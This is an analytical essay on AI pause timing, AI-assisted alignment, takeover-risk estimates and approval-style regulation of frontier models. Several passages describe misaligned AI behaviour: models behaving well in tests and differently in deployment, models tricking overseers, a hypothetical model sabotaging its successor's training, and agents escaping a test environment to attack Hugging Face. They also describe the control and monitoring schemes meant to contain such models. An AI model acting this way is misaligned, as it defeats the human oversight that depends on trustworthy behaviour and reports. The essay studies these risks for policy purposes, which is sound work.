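If better models make safety research more productive, a pause should come late. In what Alexander calls a "surgical pause", AI companies would continue until just before they could build dangerous AI and then stop, so that researchers could study the most advanced models that were still safe. The pause would last almost as long as the careful developers' lead over their rivals. In his example, the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West pauses for slightly less than two years.

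A leading company could carry out a surgical pause alone, without a law or treaty, although cooperation would buy more time. But people may not know when they are close to dangerous AI or how large their lead is. Supporters recommend being very conservative about both, which in practice means stopping earlier and for a shorter time than would be ideal.

A late pause has another advantage, because by then AI could do much of the safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI to become very useful for this at roughly the point where it triples the labour going into AI research. In the toy calculation above, tripling the labour speeds up the work by 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/3), or about 1.7 times, so a one-year pause at that point would produce as much research as 20 months would today. With a tenfold increase in labour, it would produce as much as 26 months would. The advantage could be larger if AI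 also shortened the serial steps, for example by analysing an experiment in minutes and immediately designing the next one, but it would be smaller if people had to check everything.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that extra time is more useful late in the process, because AI can help by then and going too quickly is more dangerous. It is confident that governments should slow development aggressively from roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using AI. The team members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think slowing aggressively today would clearly be good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good. They all want governments to try moderate measures immediately, so that officials gain experience before they need to do more.

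Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap puts the pause later still, when AI is capable enough to take over both AI development and safety work. The difference comes mainly from how much time each plan assumes. The roadmap is for a company that is between one and twelve months ahead of its competitors, so it has to save its lead for when a pause is most valuable. The company would spend most of the pause making its AI trustworthy enough to take over this work, and then hand it over. This seems to assume that the company can safely contain its models until the pause begins. If it can't, it may have to stop sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft, and they concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it.

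Waiting for the ideal moment to act is risky for governments. By the time officials agree that AI companies have reached Automated Coder, the companies may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind about acting. Starting early also sets a precedent that makes later action easier. But an early pause may mostly delay Automated Coder and do less to lengthen the dangerous period after it. It may also use up political support and give rivals time to catch up.

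Acting a year too early wastes some time that would have been worth more later, but waiting a year too long could mean losing the chance to act at all. Because the forecasts are so uncertain, this favours starting with moderate limits and keeping the strictest ones ready. It favours stopping everything now only if Automated Coder is very close, as some forecasters believe.

A delay can also last too long. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander argues that the risk from AI falls as alignment research continues, but that other risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulate, and advanced AI might help people avoid them. At some point another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes. He thinks that point is decades away, not centuries. He also argues against waiting too long because an international deal may collapse, a country may be training AI in secret, and better technology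 will make dangerous systems easier to build.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

The largest gains in *Plan A* come from AI labour. Governments would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when systems are roughly as capable as the best human experts, and then use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Alexander imagines them doing tens of billions of researcher-years of work, more than any human workforce could do.

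These AI researchers might themselves be misaligned, so *Plan A* relies on control rather than assuming they are trustworthy at the start. Control means arranging things so that a system can't do serious harm even if it tries. The AI researchers would work in heavily guarded data centres with connections too slow for them to copy themselves out, while AI systems from other companies watched them and reported anything suspicious to people. Their first task would be to help make AI that does honest alignment research. Only then would people rely on it for the harder problem of superintelligence.

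Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that this would work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as saying that people working with AI on alignment "are likely to converge on wrong answers." Soares thinks it's probably true that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who heard this would be unlikely to listen. More years of AI-assisted research could then make everyone more confident but no safer. But he doesn't think attempting *Plan A* would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to shut down development altogether, which he thinks has a chance of working.

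In an experiment in August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. This counts against the view that AI is useless for alignment research, and it makes the late pause more attractive because the labour it depends on has begun to exist. The result does much less to answer Soares, who fears errors that neither people nor their AI assistants recognise. Researchers can mitigate a failure only if someone has recognised it and can tell when it has become less frequent or less severe. A better test would be to hide flaws in a model or a piece of alignment research and see whether automated researchers find them without knowing what to look for.

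### The companies' own pauses

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks. These decisions show that leading companies can interrupt training without being legally required to, even under intense competition.

These short interruptions provide little evidence about whether more time makes AI safer. A few weeks may be enough to repair a test environment or improve monitoring. The July attack showed that such repairs matter, but repairing a test environment is not progress on alignment. Six weeks is only about 3% of the four years of serial work in the toy calculation, so it would be unfair to conclude from these interruptions that a longer pause would achieve nothing.

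Researchers also can't directly measure how a delay affects safety, because they can't observe how safe the next model would have been without it. Companies could partly make up for this by recording, before a pause, which problems they intended to solve and how they would recognise success, and then letting outsiders check the results. A government that imposed a longer pause could require this from the start.

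### Estimates of takeover risk

Some forecasters have estimated how much different plans would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems permanently take control from people. Nobody has data on such events, so these estimates are personal judgments.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked five situations by how much political will there is to reduce the risk:

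- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company works on the problem with limited compute and little support.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

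He estimated the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but he concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D. He also stressed how much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Someone can believe that ten years would be extremely valuable and still choose not to work on a treaty.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made a similar comparison for *AI 2040*, which Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?*. The project uses some of the same letters for different plans. Lifland gave median estimates, assuming that the main actors attempt each plan from early 2029 and considering the various ways they might carry it out. "Takeoff" here means the period between Automated Coder and AI capable of taking over. The table shows risk as 100% minus his estimate of the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover.

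| Plan in *AI 2040* | Length of takeoff | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI projects | about 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 75% | 10% |

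Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The table does not isolate the value of time. Between Plans D and C, the takeoff lengthens by only about five weeks, yet Lifland's risk estimate falls by 15 percentage points. He must think a more careful leading company accounts for most of that drop. Between Plans C+ and A, his estimate falls by 27 points for four and a half extra years, or about six points a year, but Plan A also makes nearly all AI research public. Other differences matter too. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns that a government-backed race with China could concentrate power and escalate into war. A country that gained two years through sabotage might be less able to use them well than one that gained them by agreement.

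The estimates also differ more than they first appear to. Greenblatt puts the risk under international cooperation at 7% and Lifland puts it at 28%, although Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*. Part of the gap may come from the longer period that Greenblatt assumed. Both sets put the risk in the worst case at 75%. AI Futures Project's proposals for US regulation also use 75%, falling to about 40% with careful oversight, but they offer both figures only as an example. The same small group of people produced all these numbers, so the agreement on 75% is not independent confirmation.

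Many people would start from a much lower estimate of the risk. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found *Plan A* extremely implausible because he doesn't think superintelligence would be anywhere near omnipotent. The value of extra time depends heavily on how large the risk is to begin with. If the risk at full speed is 75%, a delay that halves it is worth an enormous sacrifice. If the risk is 2%, halving it removes one percentage point. That could still save a great many lives, but the cures and other benefits postponed by the delay would weigh much more heavily in the decision.

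## How would step-by-step government approval work?

Under approval regulation, a developer would have to submit a safety case to a public authority at each checkpoint. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose a company wants to build a model called Heron in a country that requires approval at five checkpoints: before training, at set points during training, before internal deployment, before use in AI research and before release. Many of the rules in this example come from real proposals.

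### Before and during training

Heron doesn't exist when the company first applies, so the safety case describes a plan. It covers how much compute the training run will use, how the company will train Heron, which capabilities it expects, how it will protect the weights from theft, and what it will do if Heron turns out more capable than expected. The evidence comes mostly from earlier models and from inspections of the company's data centres. The company bears the burden of proof. Outside evaluators write an opinion, and the authority decides. If the authority refuses, the run doesn't start, but the company can appeal or reapply with a smaller run or better security.

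Refusal does the least damage at this stage, because the company has not yet spent the money and no model exists that could be stolen or escape. But this is also when the authority knows least, so it could approve only the first part of the run and look at the results before approving more.

Compute is convenient for placing these stops because inspectors can count it as training proceeds. Suppose Heron's run will use 10²⁷ FLOP over 150 days at constant speed, and the authority wants to review it at 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company reaches those points after 15 and 45 days of training. Each time, it submits test results from the partly trained model and compares them with its predictions. A large gap between the two should count against the company even if Heron seems harmless, because it suggests that the developers don't understand what they are building. If training stops for two weeks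 during each review, the reviews add four weeks in total. If the authority refuses to let training continue, the run stays paused and the company keeps the weights under guard, but it can use the chips for something else, such as serving customers with older models.

Tests on a partly trained model may miss abilities that appear only with later reinforcement learning. A sensible authority would therefore also require developers to stop for approval between pretraining and reinforcement learning, regardless of how much compute they have used.

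A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years to catch equally capable models. The authority can address this with a rolling threshold, which it adjusts as methods change. Miotti and Wasil want the body in charge to update its thresholds for this reason.

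### Inside the company

Once training ends, the company wants its staff to use Heron. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that this stage needs its own rules, because the models involved in the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States were not yet public.

At this checkpoint the company submits test results on hacking, biological weapons and evading human oversight. It also lists what Heron will be able to reach inside the company and explains how staff will monitor it and shut it off. Now that the model exists, the evaluators can run their own tests. If the authority still isn't convinced, access to the weights stays restricted to approved safety work until the company makes a better case or wins an appeal.

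But testing Heron requires running it, and the Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation. So the government has to approve the test environment before testing begins, perhaps as a condition of starting the training run.

Use in AI research needs separate permission because a misaligned model could do unusual harm there. Heron might write the code that trains its successor and slip in changes that make the successor share its aims. The company's safety case would set out which parts of the research Heron would do, who would review its work and how monitors would notice sabotage. To enforce a refusal, auditors would have to look at what Heron is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, which AI Futures Project considers "doable with some iteration." Some cases will be hard to classify, such as when an engineer asks Heron to speed up data-processing software that may help both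 customers and the next training run. A company that failed at this checkpoint could still use Heron for accounting or customer service while it appealed. Amodei would add a fixed waiting period before any powerful new model may help improve later ones.

### Release and appeals

Before release, the company has to show that customers can't easily misuse Heron and that it can withdraw the model if they do. The authority can also approve a limited release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get them first. Sexton also wants decisions to have time limits and to be as reversible as possible. An authority can reverse the release of a model that customers reach through the company's servers, but nobody can recall published weights, so it should demand stronger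 evidence before allowing them out.

Appeals from all five checkpoints could go first to an independent panel with technical staff, then to a court. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether Heron is safe, but they can check whether the authority followed its own rules, considered the evidence and treated competitors alike.

If a company may carry on while it appeals a refusal, it could finish the training run before the hearing. A system meant to prevent irreversible harm therefore has to keep the refusal in force until the appeal is decided. This delays the company even when the authority was wrong, which makes quick appeals important. Speed matters most during training, when a large run is waiting, and after release, when an order to withdraw a model would disrupt its users.

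### Gating, vetting and emergency orders

Miotti and Wasil's plan, which they call gating critical experiments, is the closest to the imaginary regime but is stricter in one respect. They propose two compute thresholds. Above the "danger threshold", a company would have to convince a regulator that it was keeping extinction risk acceptably low. Above the "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, training runs would be banned whatever evidence a company offered. Heron's planned run is a thousand times that limit, so the company could not apply for approval.

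Between the thresholds, government inspectors would check the company's evidence. The company might have to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot autonomously deceive people, or that bypassing its safeguards costs more than, say, $100,000. This approach comes from nuclear safety, where the American regulator aims to limit any increase in cancer risk for people living near a reactor to 0.1%.

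But Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to show this kind of safety. An authority that applied their standard honestly would have to refuse most applications until the science improved. Gating would then work much like a pause, except that a company could end it by producing the evidence.

Officials also have to be able to enforce a refusal in an emergency, so the proposal includes drills. Every few months, officials would practise halting a training run or withdrawing a model. One suggested exercise is to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

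Third Way's plan is milder. Sexton wants mandatory vetting of frontier models by CAISI or licensed private auditors before public release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. Sexton also wants oversight throughout development, but the pass-or-fail decision comes at release, after Heron has been trained and perhaps used internally for months. The aim is "not to slow AI development". Sexton argues that the White House can already veto releases through executive orders and export controls, and that vetting would make its use of that power more predictable.

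The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes another approach. According to Sexton, it would require a licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development, which is earlier than Third Way's own plan would allow. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether to block a model. If the auditors found no emergency, Heron would reach the public without anyone's approval.

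Private auditors could also approve companies too easily, since the companies they audit would pay them. OpenAI's blueprint relies on new private assessors to examine companies. In its annotations to the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies.

### Amodei's aviation model

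In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. In 2023 and 2024 Amodei had preferred transparency laws, because rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the important risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He added that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and would then need stricter measures.

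Anthropic's (2026) legislative framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Each company would publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and a document about each substantially more capable model it released. An independent evaluator, with access to the company's most capable models and unredacted reports, would publish a review and say whether it disagreed with the company's estimate of the risk.

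For enforcement, Anthropic offers a menu. Under one option, the agency could act on four kinds of violation:

- The company has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from its models "as deployed", even with safeguards.

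The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could limit the agency's power by requiring it to sue for these remedies. In an imminent emergency, it might get a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A company could challenge any remedy through fast judicial review. Lawmakers could also allow the agency to act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

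This is looser than the aviation comparison suggests. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before a new airliner can carry passengers, whereas Heron could be trained, used internally and released without anyone's permission. The agency would have to find a violation before it could intervene, so the burden of proof would largely stay with the government. If the evaluator missed a danger the agency's own scientists had spotted, the restriction on the agency's judgement could leave it unable to act. Anthropic describes the lighter options as a possible starting point, to be revisited as models advance.

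### The five principles

Amodei published his five principles for AI rules on 30 November, as Democrats prepared to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

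The largest change from June is that control would begin earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. The government could also block training and internal deployment, "subject to a defined administrative process", as summarized in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

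InfoCom reports that under the fifth principle, the government could block a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This comes close to reversing the burden of proof, because officials could block Heron by showing that it had crossed the limit and its safeguards had not kept up, without having to show that it was about to cause a disaster. Below the limits, though, a power to block is weaker than a requirement for approval, because a company may proceed while officials are busy or undecided instead of having to wait for them. The principles are an outline, and legislators could turn them into either kind of law.

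Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and says complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Otherwise a company could defend itself in a lawsuit by citing its permit, and would have less reason to look for dangers the authority had missed.

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment, which gives some idea of what a company might do to pass a checkpoint before training. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the move. Anthropic chose both the standard and the length of the delay, but under an approval regime the authority would have to agree that the work was sufficient.

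Critics doubt that the principles would bind companies in practice. Mowshowitz thinks a company required to write risk assessments could write one for the regulator and follow a different one internally, and points out that Anthropic already has a separate compliance document for SB 53. Mowshowitz also says that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they were promised, because the companies want to protect trade secrets. An approval authority could more easily insist on full access, since it could refuse to consider an incomplete application.

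Hot Air, a blog hostile to Amodei, alleges that the evaluators would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. It also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. These rules would help against financial conflicts of interest but would do less about personal ties, since the field is small and many evaluators know the people they evaluate.

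Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Bullock, quoted in Common Dreams, the only federal bill the company has supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have let the government block dangerous models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make legislation on the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes writing such a bill to see whether Anthropic backs it.

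| Proposal | Earliest control | What triggers a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's gating | Before training | The developer fails to show that the risk is acceptable, or plans a run above the cap |
| Third Way's vetting | Before public release | The model fails the evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act | During development | An auditor reports an imminent catastrophic risk and the commerce secretary acts |
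| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Usually after release | The agency finds one of the listed violations, and perhaps has to persuade a court |
| Amodei's principles of November 2026 | Before training | The government finds an unacceptable risk, or safeguards lag behind capabilities |

### A limit on each company's risk

AI Futures Project proposes judging the whole company, not just one model. A company could pass every checkpoint for Heron and still become more dangerous by running more copies, giving them more access or neglecting its monitoring. The government would cap the risk of an AI takeover that a company may impose in a given period, and outside assessors would estimate whether its plans stayed below that cap.

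Several assessors, each with employee-level access, would examine a company's plans for the coming period and estimate the risk. The authority would combine their estimates in a weighted average, using the same weights for every company. Suppose the limit is 0.9% for the month, and two equally weighted assessors put the risk from Heron's developer at 0.5% and 1.5%, so the average, 1%, is over the limit. The company could withdraw Heron from AI research, add monitoring, postpone the next training run or choose a safer but less efficient design. The authority would not need to prescribe any of these, and the company would have a reason to find the cheapest measure that reduced the estimate.

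The project illustrates the limit with its example of regulation that cuts the takeover risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. It assumes that, at full speed, going from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything would take 1.5 years. It says that with three frontier companies, each could impose an average risk of "roughly 1% per month".

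The arithmetic is short. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If every company-month carries the same independent risk *r*, the chance of getting through all of them without a takeover is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. For a total risk of 40%, that chance has to be 0.6, so

*r* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094

or about 0.9% a month. The same calculation for a total risk of 75% gives about 2.5%, so on these assumptions regulation would have to cut the monthly risk by nearly two-thirds.

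The monthly limit depends heavily on the number of companies and the length of the period:

| Companies | Months | Total risk allowed | Limit per company per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 40% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 18 | 40% | 0.57% |
| 3 | 30 | 40% | 0.57% |
| 3 | 18 | 10% | 0.20% |

The third row points to a difficulty. The example spreads the risk over 18 months, but regulation is meant to make the dangerous period last longer. If that period lasted 30 months and each company kept using its full 0.94% every month, the total risk would reach about 57%. A law would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the monthly risk. AI Futures Project also expects the risk to be lower early on and higher later, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

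These limits are extraordinarily lax by the standards of other industries. The project points out that the FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a "catastrophic failure condition" per flight-hour. A monthly risk of 0.94% is about 1 in 77,000 per hour, some 13,000 times the aviation figure. An hour of running an AI company isn't equivalent to an hour of flying, but the comparison probably understates the danger from AI, since a crash kills the people on one aircraft and a takeover could disempower or kill everyone. The project chose 40% because the United States might be able to achieve it alone. It doesn't claim that such a risk is acceptable, and it thinks that even 1% a month could be extremely difficult to reach. People who judge a 40% chance of takeover intolerable will see the example as an argument for an international halt.

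The method also depends on numbers that nobody yet produces. METR already writes risk reports with companies' cooperation, but the project notes that the one it examined contains no quantitative estimates. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover, which could mean the moment when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or something much later and more obvious. They would be slow to correct their errors from experience, because an assessor who estimated a monthly risk of 0.9% when the truth was 2.5% would still see no takeover in more than 97 company-months out of 100.

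The project's best guess at the ideal regime is a risk limit, but only if the government prepares and carries it out competently. Two of its researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, have since argued that approving models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval." Their objection also applies to a risk limit, which requires assessors to make a more precise judgement than yes or no.

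### Fixed rules or official judgement

A fixed rule needs less of this judgement. For example, a government could forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, or require every frontier company to spend a set share of its compute on serving customers. Such a rule applies equally to everyone, so officials can't easily use it to punish a company they dislike. A company might still bribe an inspector to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare the inspector's report with the compute records. Under step-by-step approval, it would be very hard to prove bias if an assessor put a favoured company's risk at 0.8% instead of 1.2%.

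The Fable 5 order shows why equal treatment matters. Sexton says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but the government responded to it very differently. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had changed. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both this order and the restrictions on OpenAI's next model within weeks. It cites legal scholars who call such intervention "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. An approval law with published criteria would constrain officials who already have considerable power over releases.

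Fixed rules can't respond to what people learn about a particular model. If monitors catch Heron trying to alter its successor, the right response is to take Heron out of use until its developers understand why. A rule about compute shares would let it keep running as long as the shares were correct. The same rule would hold back a company that had found a much safer design and wouldn't reward it for using that design. AI Futures Project also calculates that most of the delay from a constant limit on research compute would come at fairly low capability levels, before delay is most valuable.

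A law could set which models need approval, what evidence companies must submit and how long each decision may take, leaving officials to judge only whether the evidence is good enough. Every company would have the same evaluators or evaluators drawn at random from the same pool, and the authority would publish the reasons for each decision with trade secrets removed.

The law would also have to specify what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer may then release its model, so the evaluation binds companies only if CAISI finishes it in time. Under strict approval regulation, the developer has to wait, and an overworked authority could cause a long pause that nobody had decided on. Approval can be slow in drug regulation, where Amodei puts the typical path through the American and European systems at seven to eight years. The default also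 affects what companies will lobby for. If they can release without a decision, they benefit from a weak regulator, but if they have to wait for one, they have a reason to want a regulator with enough staff to answer on time.

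## Could a regulator tell whether a model is safe enough to approve?

A prompt decision is of little use if the regulator can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Drug regulators make a similar judgement about every new medicine, so people who want approval regulation for AI often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the comparison holds. Drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the FDA can require tests and veto the next step. They also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because new drugs earn more than old ones and they will soon apply again.

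### What makes drug approval work

A drug company seeks approval for a particular molecule and sells the same molecule it tested. It tests the molecule on animals, then on healthy people to look for toxic effects, and then on patients. Those patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, so the trials are a reasonable guide to what will happen in use.

Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, and researchers have spent decades learning to detect liver damage and estimate its likelihood. If enough patients take part in a trial, ordinary statistics will show how often the harm occurs.

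Drug development is hard to hide, which helps regulators. Companies register their experimental drugs with the regulator, outside scientists help design the trials, and insurers are unlikely to pay for a medicine that isn't on an official list. After approval, the regulator collects reports of side effects and can change the label or withdraw the drug.

Even under this system, companies can leave promised studies undone for years. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator has much less influence once a product is on sale, which is a reason to require the important evidence before approval.

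### Where frontier AI fits badly

An AI authority would find it harder than a drug regulator to say what it has approved. Suppose it approves Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section. A customer then fine-tunes Heron or connects it to new software, and either change may make it more dangerous. If the law treats every change as a new model, applications will overwhelm the authority, but if it ignores most changes, the public may use a version nobody tested. Evidence is also harder to combine. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, but an incident with one version of Heron may reveal little about another.

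In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers in other industries first define the system by drawing a boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for. They then argue that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use under stated conditions. It isn't obvious where Heron's boundary lies, since its safety depends partly on monitoring software and on staff who respond to alarms. The stated conditions may also fail to hold. OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to stay inside a test environment, so a safety case that assumed they would stay there would have missed the danger. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, thinks it is unclear whether the established methods work for advanced AI at all.

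A model that fails its tests is also riskier to keep than a drug that fails its trials, because someone is more likely to steal a copy and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centres where they take place.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody has a full list of the possible harms or knows how likely they are. Testers tend to look for what they have already imagined. Regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and AI testers may have similar blind spots. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of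 computing power, but tests written a year earlier might well not have looked for it.

In other respects, frontier AI suits approval regulation quite well. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, and training uses so many chips that data centre operators may notice a run even if the developer doesn't report it. This could change if better methods let smaller organisations build equally dangerous models. For now, a regulator could probably identify which developers should apply for approval, but it would have much more trouble judging their applications. Carpenter and Ezell stress that they have not shown approval to be impossible, and that better tests or a different industry structure could make AI better suited to it.

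### What tests can measure

One common measure of capability, METR's "time horizon", has already reached its limit. It is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator could use these tasks to establish that a new model is very capable, but not to enforce a limit of, say, 60 hours.

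METR can write longer tasks, but checking how long skilled people need for them takes time, and models improve in the meantime. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. If that continues, each new set of tests will go out of date sooner.

A time horizon also measures only what a model can do, while the authority needs to know what Heron will do when nobody is testing it. Carpenter and Ezell cite research suggesting that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in real use. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because a molecule affects the liver in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. If Heron can recognise a test, repeating the same kind of test may add little evidence about how it will behave in real use.

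Testers can look for other evidence, such as the reasoning many models write out before they answer. This can reveal a plan that isn't apparent from the answer, but only as long as people can follow the reasoning and it reflects what produces the behaviour. Common Dreams reports that some people inside the industry fear their newest models are becoming able to trick the people overseeing them. Their fear is a reason to treat clean test results with caution, though it doesn't show how often such deception happens.

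Anthropic warned investors in its filing for a stock market listing, which Kornbluh quotes, that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify." Companies list many risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic expects to do this. But it would be strange for a regulator with less access than the developer to claim more confidence.

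Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Kornbluh describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, posed as would-be attackers. Within 12 hours, each of four leading chatbots had given them usable plans for an attack on the power grid and for a bombing. This showed that the safeguards were inadequate. If the investigators had failed, it would have shown only that they couldn't get such plans in the time they had.

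### An example of imperfect screening

An authority doesn't need perfect tests to reduce the risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5% of the models companies submit are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The test catches 40 of them and misses 10. It also stops 95 of the 950 safe models and passes 855. The authority therefore approves 865 models, and the dangerous share is

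10 / 865 ≈ 1.2%

That is much better than 5%, but the authority will approve more than one model. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 approved models is dangerous is

1 − (1 − 0.0116)²⁰ ≈ 21%

The table shows how this changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Safe models refused | Approved models that are dangerous | Chance of at least one in 20 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
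| No test | 0% | 5% | 64% |
| The test described above | 10% | 1.2% | 21% |
| The test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 10% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 20% of submitted models are dangerous | 10% | 5.3% | 66% |
| A second, independent test of the same quality | 19% | 0.3% | 5% |
| A stricter test that catches 95% | 50% | 0.5% | 10% |

Whether a 21% chance is acceptable depends on what "dangerous" means. If a dangerous model is one that sometimes helps with fraud, the authority can withdraw it and the screening has been worthwhile. If it is one that could permanently take control from people, 21% is far too high.

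A test that passed 90% of safe models would have to reject more than 98% of dangerous ones for only one in a thousand approved models to be dangerous. Even then, the chance that at least one of 20 approved models was dangerous would be about 2%.

In the original example, the authority refuses 135 models, and 95 of them, or about 70%, are safe. Companies could truthfully say that most refusals were mistakes, although nobody would know which ones. This political pressure might lead the authority to lower its standards without any new evidence that the models were safer.

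A real authority wouldn't know these percentages. A drug regulator can compare its predictions with what later happens to patients, but nobody has a large collection of frontier models already sorted into safe and dangerous. Testers can build deliberately flawed models and count how many they catch, though accidental flaws may look different. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because models from companies that use the same training method may share a flaw that the test misses every time.

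### Westover and Sheffield's objection

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover and Nathan Sheffield (2026) argue that approval based on safety cases would fail in practice. The essay criticizes the method in general, although Common Dreams presents it as a criticism of the legislative outline that Amodei published the same day, 30 November.

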